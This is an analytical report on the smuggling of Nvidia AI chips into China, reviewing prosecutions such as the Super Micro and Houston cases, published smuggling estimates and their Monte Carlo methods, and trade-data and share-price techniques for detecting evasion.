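Duplicate listings do little harm when the question is whether a chip model has reached China. If 40 brokers advertise the same B200 server, there is still a B200 server in China. A bigger problem is that dealers may advertise a chip before they have it. 3DTested's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* reports that some were already promising B300s in July 2025. The first listing is therefore only a rough guide to when a model arrives. An investigator posing as a customer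 could check that a server exists by asking to test it before paying.

A change in the number of listings is much harder to interpret. Thousands of B300s came up for sale after the November rule on rentals, and Jack Duhamel, president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI hardware, told CNBC that the rule was the direct cause. Two other people said the chips had been meant for data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Meanwhile, resellers in Shenzhen were running out of B300 servers. Anyone who added up all the offers would have concluded that chips were becoming easier to get, but in Shenzhen they were becoming scarcer.

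A fall in listings would also be ambiguous, because dealers might have fewer chips or might have moved their business to private chats. To detect a trend, a regulator would need to repeat the same search every month and remove duplicates, perhaps by looking for photographs that appear in more than one listing. No public count from 2026 seems comparable with CNAS's.

Listings are also a poor way to find out who ends up using the chips, because sellers post them before they have a buyer.

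## Which evidence exposed the known smuggling cases?

In the known smuggling cases, the earliest recorded suspicions came mostly from suppliers' own checks and from mismatches between what a company had imported and what it could show. No court paper or news report describes a case that started because of a price, an online listing, a power reading or a strong AI model. But prosecutors often don't disclose what first made them suspicious, and some accounts begin after agents had already started investigating.

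### Super Micro

The largest prosecution involves servers made by Super Micro. The defendants are Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that they had a Southeast Asian company order servers in its own name, repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

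The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers it ordered ended up in China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. They don't give a total for the servers that went there, though news reports often treat the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips. At the same average price, $510 million would have bought about 16,000, enough for 2,000 eight-chip servers.

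The first recorded suspicion came from inside Super Micro. As the buyer's orders grew, the company's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data-center space for its servers.

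The false leases suggest that someone at Super Micro doubted the buyer's capacity, as Grunewald later did after estimating how much power the servers would need.

It is unclear whether the compliance staff's doubts led to the criminal investigation. Epoch AI attributes a hold on the shipments to BIS, which would mean the government was suspicious early, but the summary of the indictment mentions only the company's own holds. The U.S. Department of Justice doesn't explain what started the investigation.

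Inspections nearly cleared the buyer. In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes, but prosecutors allege that these were replicas. Switching on a few machines would have exposed the replicas that the count missed.

The conspirators allegedly reused some of the replicas that December for a Commerce Department inspection. Sun is accused of answering questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. The surveillance recording of him preparing the replicas the day before the inspection is much better evidence than anything inspectors could have learned by counting boxes.

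The Financial Times' July 2025 investigation of $1 billion in smuggled chips repeatedly mentioned Super Micro's servers as popular on the black market in China. It covered sales from the same spring in which the $510 million worth of servers allegedly went there. But Epoch AI points out that nobody can tell how many of the servers in the investigation came through this buyer. The sales contracts were good evidence that Super Micro's servers were reaching China, but they didn't identify the customer who was diverting them. Super Micro's audit followed a month after the article, though no public document connects the two.

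Much of the later evidence came from private messages. In one exchange, an executive sent Liaw a news article about people accused of routing Nvidia chips to China and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw tried to reassure the executive and kept asking about orders, according to Fortune (2026).

Reports differ on when the scheme began. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) puts the start around 2024, while *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) gives October 2023. Either way, the scheme had run for roughly two years before the first arrests in March 2026.

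Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. He has to testify if prosecutors ask him, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang is still at large in Taiwan. Super Micro is not a defendant, and its chief executive says the people involved deceived the company.

### Megaspeed

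The main public evidence against Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, was the gap between the at least 136,000 GPUs it had imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI values the missing 50,000 at about $1.7 billion. Assuming 80% of them were B200s, it estimates that they are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s.

The gap may not be what first attracted attention. Megaspeed's chief executive was also under scrutiny for close ties to China.

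On December 8, 2026, prosecutors announced a new indictment that connects Megaspeed with the Super Micro case. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), they accuse Shuwei "Sam" Shao of conspiring with Liaw and Chang to divert servers to China, partly "on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers". Megaspeed isn't one of the three defendants.

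The indictment makes the suspicion of Megaspeed more credible, but it may not explain the missing chips. In April, Epoch AI thought Megaspeed was a different company from the buyer in the Super Micro case. According to the reporting it relied on, Megaspeed got its hardware from Nvidia and another server maker, Aivres. If so, the diverted Super Micro servers may never have been among the GPUs Megaspeed imported, in which case they can't account for the missing chips.

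### The Houston case

The most detailed account of an investigation comes from a Houston case. In *Criminal Complaint*, BIS special agent Tyler Fox (2025) describes under oath a network that had been smuggling Nvidia chips to China since at least November 2023.

The turning point came on May 10, 2025, about 18 months later, when a representative of a US logistics company told agents that 14 pallets were waiting in a New Jersey warehouse and 26 more were on the way. The customer's orders had given the weight and size of the goods but omitted the usual description of the contents. The representative had seen engineers testing the goods, which were marked "Nvidia", and had taken photographs.

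Fox writes that agents were already investigating the scheme when they heard about the pallets in this interview, but doesn't say what led them to start.

Two days later an undercover agent visited the warehouse and watched two men cover the Nvidia labels with those of a made-up brand, Sandkyan. When the agent asked why, one of the men said it was for "export purposes".

Agents also searched US export records that month and found that a New York shipping company had been declaring "adapter groups" and similar goods since March 12, mostly bound for an air freight facility near Toronto. The company had left the export classification blank and stated that no license was required. One March shipment to Hong Kong contained 23 "Sandkyan" adapters. The records had therefore contained signs of the scheme for two months, but adapters are an ordinary export, and an official who hadn't heard about the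 warehouse would have had no reason to suspect the fake brand.

When agents removed the chips, the smugglers thought the undercover agent had stolen them. They offered him $1 million to return the chips if their own people could check the goods first. Six inspectors came, at least four of them employees of a Virginia IT company with a Chinese parent. Benlin Yuan, the company's president, had arranged their visit, according to Fox. The ruse led agents from $30 million worth of equipment to some of the people behind the smuggling.

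Another employee of Yuan's company had agreed to help investigators after they approached him. On May 28 he told them about a separate batch of 85 A100s in the company's office. The chips were worth about $663,000 and equivalent to about 27 H100s, far too few to show up in a satellite image or affect a market price. Agents followed the chips to a warehouse in New Jersey, where new labels described them as "contactor controllers". After the agents' visit, the destination on the shipping papers changed from Germany to Taiwan.

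Fox also describes a Houston company, almost certainly Alan Hao Hsu's Hao Global, that bought at least $60 million worth of GPUs from one supplier. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, puts the whole Hao Global scheme at $160 million, including attempted exports. According to Epoch AI, a plea deal indicates that 1,776 of the chips reached China.

### Orders that suppliers stopped

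Some would-be smugglers never get any chips. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged plan, begun in May 2023, to buy servers in the names of Thai companies and send them to China. That October, one of the defendants, Tommy Shad English, ordered 750 servers, 600 of which contained restricted chips, from a California hardware company for about $170 million.

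The supplier became suspicious in January 2024, when English asked it to add his two partners to an email discussion. One partner's company was in China. The supplier also found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was included. The next month, the chipmaker couldn't verify the Thai buyer. The sale fell through, as did a second order for 500 servers.

These checks worked within months, but prosecutors didn't file charges until March 2026, nearly three years after the plan began. They don't disclose whether either company had reported the orders. Their later evidence includes text messages. In one, Stanley Yi Zheng, another defendant, discussed what the chips were worth in China. Prosecutors treat the message as a sign that the group knew where the chips would go, so the Chinese price served as evidence of intent.

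### Tampa, Los Angeles and Taiwan

Public accounts of three other cases explain how the alleged schemes worked but seem to leave out how investigators found them.

In the Tampa case, the supposed real-estate firm Janford Realtor exported 400 A100s through Malaysia and Thailand and received $3.89 million from China, according to Dennis. Agents stopped a later shipment of 50 H200s.

In a case made public on October 1, 2026, prosecutors in Los Angeles accuse Greg Lui's company, Earthmade Computer, of sending servers to China through Kuala Lumpur in a $300 million scheme. EconoTimes describes a Los Angeles case, possibly the same one, in which shipments labeled for Malaysia or Singapore left the United States with apparently valid papers. Neither destination required a license at the time, so the shipments would have looked legal to anyone checking only the export records.

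The Taiwanese case became public on August 24, 2026, when prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people, including Super Micro employees, over 130 B300 servers. Prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). These are the first known charges against anyone working for Nvidia over alleged illegal exports. Prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers entered China, or 592 chips at eight per server.

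### Nvidia's checks and Chinese-owned buyers

The Taiwanese charges suggest a weakness in relying on suppliers to catch smugglers, because prosecutors in both that case and the Super Micro case accuse some of the suppliers' own staff. Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, reported in October that US officials had pointed to gaps in Nvidia's due diligence. On November 30 Nvidia announced a new compliance officer who will report to the chief executive and the board.

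In another report that autumn, CBS News found that some Chinese-owned US companies with advanced Nvidia chips had leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to ANI's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

This may have been legal. Buying a chip in the United States is not an export, even if the buyer has a Chinese owner. Until November 19, sending the chip on to Malaysia or Thailand generally required no license, as long as the recipient wasn't Chinese and the chip was meant to stay there.

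Fox alleges that Yuan, whose company was also Chinese-owned, conspired to export chips to China without a license and discussed giving BIS false information about who the customer was. The accusation doesn't depend on who owned the company. A regulator who treated Chinese ownership alone as a sign of smuggling would probably investigate many innocent companies.

### The cases by type of evidence

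| Type of evidence | Earliest recorded suspicion | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tips and informants | None disclosed | Houston |
| Company records and compliance checks | Super Micro, Thai orders | Houston |
| Customs and import data | Possibly Megaspeed | Houston |
| Inspections and surveillance | None disclosed | Super Micro, Megaspeed, Houston |
| Private messages | None disclosed | Super Micro, Houston, Thai orders |
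| Online listings | None disclosed | None disclosed |
| Prices | None disclosed | Thai orders, as evidence of intent |
| Power data | None disclosed | None disclosed |
| Model releases | None disclosed | None disclosed |
| Origin not disclosed | Houston, Tampa, Los Angeles, Taiwan | |

Listings, prices, power data and model releases are not known to have started any of these cases. But only three cases have a recorded early suspicion, and even in those, something else may have alerted the government. If these four signals actually started 30% of all cases, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that none of three randomly chosen cases started that way.

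Prosecutors also have good reasons to hide how a case began, such as protecting an informant or an intelligence source. Fox states that his affidavit doesn't include everything he knows. BIS might have investigated a supplier more closely because of a newspaper's count of online sellers, even if no indictment mentioned the count.

Criminal cases also tend to rely on evidence that can help convict a particular person, such as a message or a false lease. A high chip price in Shenzhen doesn't identify any particular smuggler. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models did attract attention in the accusations against the two companies, but those accusations have apparently not led to criminal charges.

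The table can't include schemes that nobody has discovered. In all the best-documented cases, an outsider, such as a supplier with a large order to approve or a warehouse company handling unlabeled pallets, had a chance to notice something.

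## How have analysts estimated total smuggling?

Known smuggling cases account for less than half of the computing power that analysts think smugglers have brought into China. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated the total by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It averaged two estimates, one based on chips that went missing outside China and the other on chips that dealers sold inside it. Neither estimate counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

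### Adding up the alleged cases

For the first version, Epoch AI listed 12 cases from indictments and news investigations. They range from a college student with six A100s to the Super Micro case, with about 80,000 chips. Together the cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The list leaves out shipments that authorities are known to have stopped.

Super Micro and Megaspeed account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100e, so the total depends heavily on how many of those chips reached China. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the Super Micro servers did, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It also assumed that about 80% of what the allegations describe is accurate. To allow for undiscovered smuggling, it then divided by the detection rate, which it guessed was about 25%.

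The middle values of these assumptions give a rough version of the calculation:

| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| Super Micro: three-quarters of 141,000 | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed: half of 111,000 | 55,000 |
| The other ten cases | 30,000 |
| Subtotal | 191,000 |
| Multiplied by 80% for accuracy | 153,000 |
| Divided by 25% for undetected smuggling | 610,000 |

Epoch AI's own median for this route is lower, at about 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. It is presumably lower because Epoch AI's model uses the whole range of each assumption instead of the middle.

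### The detection rate

The last step, multiplying the total by four, has the least evidence behind it. The next table shows how the result changes with the detection rate, first for the raw allegations and then for the 153,000 H100e left after the other corrections.

| Detection rate | Total implied by 282,000 H100e | Total implied by 153,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
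| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |

The totals in the last column range from 190,000 to 1.5 million, almost the same as Epoch AI's 90% interval for this route. Uncertainty about the detection rate alone could therefore produce nearly all of the interval's width.

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 10–80% for the detection rate in its main text but 10–60% in a footnote. The medians are nearly the same, so the discrepancy mostly affects the low end of the smuggling estimate.

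The 25% detection rate draws on research into other crimes. Epoch AI cites detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, and considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because catching one offender can reveal years of earlier deals. That is a sensible argument for a rate above the share of shipments that customs officers stop, but it doesn't show that the rate is 25% rather than 15% or 50%.

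The calculation also needs the share of smuggled chips that investigators have detected, which may differ a lot from the share of smugglers they have detected. Suppose one scheme moves 80,000 chips and 99 others move 1,000 each. An investigator who catches only the largest has detected 1% of the schemes but 45% of the chips. Large schemes are probably easier to find, so a detection rate based on the number of offenders would probably make the estimate too high.

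Epoch AI calls it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e. Its own model supports slightly less confidence, since the 90% interval starts at 290,000 and leaves a 5% chance that the total is below that.

### What a Monte Carlo simulation does

All the published totals come from Monte Carlo simulations, a way to calculate with uncertain numbers. The analyst gives each unknown a range and says which values in it are more likely. A computer then picks a random value for each unknown, calculates the total, and repeats the process many times. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes 200,000 such rounds. The median is the middle result when the totals are sorted, and the 90% interval is the range left after removing the lowest and highest 5%.

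In one round, for example, the computer might pick 40% as the detection rate and 10,000 as the number of Megaspeed's missing chips that went to China. In the next, it might pick 12% and 45,000, which would give a much higher total.

The simulation doesn't add any evidence. If the true detection rate is 5% and the analyst has set the simulation to draw mostly from values between 10% and 80%, a million runs will give a more precise estimate that is still wrong. A 90% interval from such a model means that the analyst would be 90% confident if all the assumed ranges were right.

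### Multiplying sellers by sales

In its other method, Epoch AI starts from the Chinese market. It multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds the chips that buyers obtain without a dealer.

The inputs for 2024 come from CNAS, which assumed there were 38 to 150 sellers, each handling 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or about 200 to 12,000 a year. The low figure for chips per seller comes from the average in news reports, and the high one comes from sellers who regularly fill large orders.

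Taking a middle value for each range gives about 75 dealers with 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers, with a range from 57% to 96%. Dividing 120,000 by 82% gives a total of roughly 146,000 smuggled chips for 2024.

The range for sales per seller matters most here. A seller at the top handles as many chips as 59 sellers at the bottom, so a few big dealers could supply most of the market. The estimate also depends on how much sellers' sales rise and fall together. Treating sellers as independent would make the total look far too certain, because good and bad years would nearly cancel out across 75 sellers, while assuming they all do well or badly together would make the range for the total unrealistically wide. Epoch AI chose something in between, with part of each seller's sales depending on the state of the whole market.

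For 2025 it widened the range to between 20 and 200 sellers, because journalists had published fewer counts. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July, when the US government was blocking sales of the H20 and one distributor reportedly sold almost $400 million of servers. This method gives a median estimate of about 700,000 H100e over the whole period, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

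### Averaging the two routes

Epoch AI gave more weight to the route based on diversion cases, which produced an estimate of 530,000, because indictments often include quantities. Even so, the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the other route's 700,000, because of how the random draws were averaged.

Suppose each of the two routes could give 300,000, 500,000 or 1 million with equal probability, so both medians are 500,000. Averaging every possible pair gives nine results, and their median is 650,000. The high values pull the averages up more than the low ones pull them down.

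Averaging also makes the range narrower. In the example, each route gives 1 million a third of the time, but the average is 1 million only when both do, which happens a ninth of the time. Epoch AI's combined interval is narrower than either route's for the same reason. A narrower range makes sense if both routes are roughly right and their errors are unrelated. If one of them is badly wrong and nobody knows which, the range should cover both original ranges, or roughly 200,000 to 2 million.

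The two routes share some evidence. Five small cases appear in both, and some of the servers that the Financial Times saw on sale in 2025 may have come from the Super Micro scheme. But the five cases make up only about 3% of the diversion total, so the routes are more independent of each other than most published estimates are.

Epoch AI also divides its totals by quarter. It divided the 2024 total to follow Nvidia's H100 production three months earlier, so the steady rise over that year is an assumption and isn't evidence that smuggling grew from one quarter to the next.

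### Why the estimates agree

CNAS and ChinaTalk have published the main alternatives. The table gives medians, with 90% intervals in brackets, as Epoch AI compares them.

| Year and source | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| 2024, Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
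| 2025, Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |

The chip counts are closer together than the H100e figures because the analysts disagreed about which chips smugglers were buying. Epoch AI assumed more H100s and H200s in 2024 and more of the faster Blackwells in 2025.

CNAS modeled two kinds of smuggling. In one, many small shell companies each buy a few chips from resellers. In the other, between one and ten cloud companies act as fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sending 40–99% of them to China. CNAS estimated a 75% chance that smugglers relied on small shell companies alone in 2024, about a 20% chance that they used both methods, and a 5% chance that its whole framework was wrong.

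The largest cases since then look more like fronts. Megaspeed and Aperia are both cloud companies. Aperia is based in Singapore, and its chief executive has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. But most of Megaspeed's missing chips are Blackwells, which hardly existed in 2024, so CNAS may have been right about that year.

ChinaTalk published its estimate after the Super Micro arrests in March 2026. It took CNAS's figure of 140,000 chips for 2024, counted each chip as one H100 equivalent (H100e), and added 312,000 H100e for 2025 from a similar simulation of its own, for a total of 452,000 H100e. Its range for the total, 193,500 to 1.345 million, apparently comes from adding the low ends for the two years and then the high ends. That range is too wide unless the errors for the two years always go in the same direction.

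The medians are within a factor of two of each other, but this is weak confirmation because both later estimates build on CNAS's. Epoch AI also used much of the same reporting for 2025 as ChinaTalk, and thanks the analysts behind both other estimates for their feedback. If dealers actually sell half as many chips as CNAS assumed, all three totals are too high for the same reason. Only Epoch AI's count of diversion cases would avoid that error, but it depends on an estimated detection rate, which could also be wrong.

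Estimates also agree easily when their ranges are so wide. The top of CNAS's range is about 45 times the bottom, so another analyst's estimate could be three times CNAS's median and still fall well within the range.

One new case can change these estimates a lot. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 H100e before the news about Super Micro, which raised it by 30%. The analysts who later wrote the CNAS report revised an earlier forecast even more. In October 2023 they gave a 50% chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024, and their later estimate for that year was 11 times that number.

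### A check from the demand side

ChinaTalk tried to check its figures by estimating China's computing power from the work that Chinese AI systems do. In the companion article, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino adds up the computing needs of chatbots, business customers, recommendation systems, surveillance and model training, and concludes that China had at least 558,000 H100e installed. Corvino then assumes that only 20% of the chips China had bought were working at any moment, which implies a total of 2.8 million H100e.

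That matches the total ChinaTalk had reached by counting chips from every source, and the two analysts didn't compare numbers until they had finished, so this agreement is more independent than the one with CNAS. But it is weak evidence of how much smuggling there was. Smuggled chips make up only 452,000 of the 2.8 million, while the demand estimate runs from 1.9 million if 30% of the chips are working to 5.6 million if 10% are. The total would still fall within that range if smuggling were zero, or twice what ChinaTalk thought. Lowering the assumed share of working chips from 20% to 17% would add almost 500,000 H100e, more than all the smuggled chips in the estimate.

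### Nvidia's objections and newer allegations

How significant smuggling is depends partly on what it is compared with. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but a third of China's. Nvidia, which Tom's Hardware quotes as calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket", could lose every smuggled sale without much effect on its revenue, but Chinese developers would lose a great deal.

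A more specific objection is that Megaspeed's chips may not have been diverted. According to Grunewald, Nvidia says it identified "substantially" all of the company's chips after visiting more warehouses, though it hasn't said how many it found there. If Nvidia is right, nearly 111,000 H100e should come off the list of alleged diversions, leaving about 171,000. The estimated total in the rough calculation above would then fall from 610,000 to about 430,000.

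Nvidia's count may be unreliable. The company told US officials it had visited eight data-center operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the result, since evidence of large-scale smuggling could lead to tighter export rules. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

CNAS expects that its model makes smuggling look easier than it is, because the model covers ways large-scale smuggling could succeed rather than ways it could fail.

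Newer allegations suggest a higher total. The Los Angeles case alone involves more than $300 million worth of servers (Popa 2026, *US charges man with smuggling $300mn of AI servers to China*). If those servers had the same ratio of computing power to price as the ones in the Super Micro case, they would amount to about 17,000 H100e.

In November, The Information cited two people who know a Megaspeed executive as saying that she had helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China, according to Grunewald. That is more chips than in all 12 of Epoch AI's cases combined. Nobody has said how many are the same chips that Megaspeed bought, and some may have arrived in 2026.

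If the 240,000 chips were all new and had all arrived by the end of 2025, the known cases would involve about 397,000 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled chips is 466,000. Either investigators would then have uncovered 85% of smuggled chips or the true total is well above 466,000, though both could be partly true. Keeping the detection rate at 25% and dividing 397,000 by it would give a total of 1.6 million, but such a large discovery is a reason to think that investigators find more than a quarter of smuggled chips.

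Nobody seems to have published a new smuggling total that includes 2026. The closest is Grunewald's estimate that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's figures give a similar share, about 52%, but more than two-thirds of that is capacity rented abroad. Grunewald also co-wrote the CNAS report, so Grunewald's estimate is not independent of it.

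### What would validate a total

The best check would be a random audit, which tax authorities use to estimate evasion. Suppose inspectors chose 2,000 chips at random from those Nvidia's partners had sold to Southeast Asia and asked the owners to show them. If 100 were missing, about 5% of all the chips sold there would be missing, give or take one percentage point. The result wouldn't depend on a detection rate, because the inspectors wouldn't be choosing suspicious buyers. The inspectors would have to switch the machines on, in case some were dummies, and find out where the missing chips had gone.

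Another method would measure the detection rate directly. An investigator could collect serial numbers from smuggled servers in China, perhaps from dealers or repair shops, and ask the manufacturers who first bought them. If 30 out of 100 came from buyers who were already under investigation, the detection rate would be about 30%. The sample would have to be reasonably representative, and smugglers who alter serial numbers would make their servers look as if they came from unknown schemes. Still, a few hundred serial numbers might narrow the estimates more than another simulation would.

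Economists have also developed ways to estimate illegal trade without waiting for anyone to get caught. Two of them might work for chips.

### Goods missing from trade records

When goods cross a border, both countries normally record them. In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004), Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei used these paired records to study trade between Hong Kong and mainland China in the late 1990s. For each type of product, they compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong. Exporters in Hong Kong had little reason to lie, but importers in China could save money by declaring less.

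Trade records disagree for many innocent reasons, so a gap alone would not have proved evasion. In their main test, Fisman and Wei found that the gap was larger for products with higher taxes. Each additional percentage point of tax was associated with about 3% more evasion, so a product taxed at 40% would have roughly 30% more than one taxed at 30%. The gap was also smaller when similar products had high taxes, which suggests that some importers declared heavily taxed goods as lightly taxed ones. Sloppy record-keeping would produce these patterns only if the errors happened to vary with tax rates.

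With AI servers, the incentives are reversed. A Chinese importer could usually declare a smuggled server and pay the duty, at least until customs officers began checking for advanced chips in autumn 2025, but the exporter in Malaysia had a reason to hide the shipment. If smugglers acted on these incentives, China should have recorded more servers arriving from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded leaving for China.

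Juniewicz of Epoch AI found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the ratio of computing power to price in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 180,000 H100e, or 27% of Epoch AI's estimate for all routes.

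Recent seizures show how such a gap could arise. In June 2026, Malaysian customs found 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit, declared as "computer components", at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that in October, Malaysia announced it had intercepted another shipment, worth $12.2 million and declared as electric components. Both shipments were bound for elsewhere in Asia. Had they left, Malaysia's records would not have counted them as server exports.

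But legal trade probably explains part of the gap. Importing countries generally record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they think the goods are going. If a factory in Malaysia sells an ordinary server to a trader in Hong Kong, who resells it to a buyer in Shenzhen, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. The figures also cover servers in general, not just those with restricted chips.

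The gap can also miss smuggling. If both the exporter and the importer call a server an "adapter", the two countries' records will match. A server that someone drives from Hong Kong to Shenzhen without declaring it won't appear in China's records. Since Chinese customs began its checks, importers have had more reason to lie, so the gap may shrink even if smuggling doesn't.

A version closer to Fisman and Wei's would test whether the gap changes with the incentive to smuggle. Suppose the gap for servers widened after the US tightened its rules in October 2023, and again after it restricted the H20 in April 2025, while the gap for laptops, which nobody needs to smuggle, stayed the same. Innocent differences in record-keeping would then be a poor explanation. The two-year total can't show whether this happened, but monthly trade records might.

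Other uses of trade data are less promising. C4ADS searched for records that name the chips and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than 1% of the Malaysian gap, presumably because few smugglers name the chips on customs forms.

A surge in shipments to a transit country is hard to interpret. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion worth of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, compared with $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware. Smugglers may have bought some of these systems. But Malaysia was also building data centers, and buyers were hurrying to get chips before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect.

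### What share prices might reveal

Stefano DellaVigna and Eliana La Ferrara tried a less direct approach in *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade* (2010). They reasoned that some investors might know which companies were selling weapons to countries under an arms embargo, and that share prices would reflect this knowledge.

They looked at events that suddenly intensified or eased a war in an embargoed country. If fighting gets worse, an arms maker that obeys the embargo gains nothing, and may lose a little because the embargo will probably last longer. A company that sells there illegally can expect more business, so its share price should rise.

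DellaVigna and La Ferrara found no significant effect for arms makers as a whole, but they found a large and highly significant rise for companies based in countries with high corruption and little openness about arms sales. Their method also identified individual companies as possible violators, and these tended to have more internet stories linking them to embargoes.

For chips, the event might be the US decision in April 2025 to require licenses for the H20, which cut legal sales and made smuggling more profitable. A server maker or distributor whose shares rose on the news would deserve a closer look. However, Chinese chipmakers could gain legally, because the decision removed a competitor.

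The bigger problem is that most companies accused of diverting chips aren't publicly traded. Nvidia and Super Micro are, but smuggled chips are such a small part of Nvidia's business that even a large change in smuggling might not visibly affect its share price. Super Micro's share price would be more sensitive to smuggling, but it also reacts to changes in legal demand for AI servers. A regulator who tested 200 innocent companies at the usual 5% significance level would expect about ten to look suspicious by chance.

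## Which evasion leaves no outside trace, and when do signals change meaning?

The published smuggling totals count only illegally moved chips. They exclude cases where a company removes a limit from its own chips or uses them for forbidden work, because those chips don't move. These kinds of evasion may also leave most outside signals unchanged.

### What each kind of evasion changes

| Outside signal | Diversion | Removed limit | Forbidden workload |
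|---|---|---|---|
| Gray-market prices | Respond, but also to demand | Usually unchanged | Usually unchanged |
| Premium for unlocked chips | Unchanged | Possible if someone sells them | Unchanged |
| Listings and tenders | Often show chips for sale | Show only unlocked chips for sale | May show a rental |
| Buildings seen from above | May show a new site, or a buyer without one | Unchanged | Unchanged |
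| Total power draw | May not match the buyer's purchases | May rise if the limit capped speed | Nearly unchanged |
| Unexpectedly strong model | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |

Diversion leaves the most traces because somebody has to buy, ship and house the chips. The data center where they should be may be too small for the number its owner bought, and the diverted chips may turn up in servers for sale in Shenzhen.

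Suppose instead that a company's own engineers remove the limit from 10,000 chips in a registered data center. Nobody has sold an unlocked chip, so there may be no price premium to observe, and the cooling equipment looks the same from above. Power draw would rise if the limit had capped the chips' speed, but it might hardly change if the limit had only stopped the chips from joining a larger cluster.

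A forbidden workload leaves more evidence if it is run for a customer. A rental usually produces contracts and invoices, and sometimes financing documents like those that named Moonshot as the user of servers in Qingyang. A company that runs the workload for itself needs none of these documents.

Any of the three kinds of evasion could lead to a strong model, so outsiders can't tell from the model's strength which kind occurred. If the developer keeps the model secret, they don't see this signal.

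Research on treaties reaches a similar conclusion. Wasil and colleagues think methods that need no cooperation can find large AI facilities but are limited in identifying violations that happen in software. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues also think outside observation is of limited use for enforcing rules about computations, because one country can't reliably learn the details of another's computing.

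### 5,000 chips out of 100,000

Suppose a company has told a regulator about a data center with 100,000 H100s, and 5,000 of them start running a forbidden job. The site draws about 100 MW, and those 5,000 chips account for about 5 MW of it.

To judge whether anyone would notice, the regulator needs to know how much the load normally varies. Li (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, analyzed six months of records from 155,410 GPUs in 17 clusters belonging to the Chinese company Alibaba. Their power demand averaged 55.8 MW, and the gap between each day's high and low averaged 3.42 MW, or 6.13% of average demand. At a 100 MW site, the same percentage would be about 6 MW.

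| What the 5,000 chips would otherwise do | Change in the site's load | Share of the ordinary daily swing |
|---|---|---|
| Similar permitted work | About 0 | About 0 |
| Sit idle but switched on | Up to 3 MW | Up to half |
| Stay switched off | 5 MW | About four-fifths |

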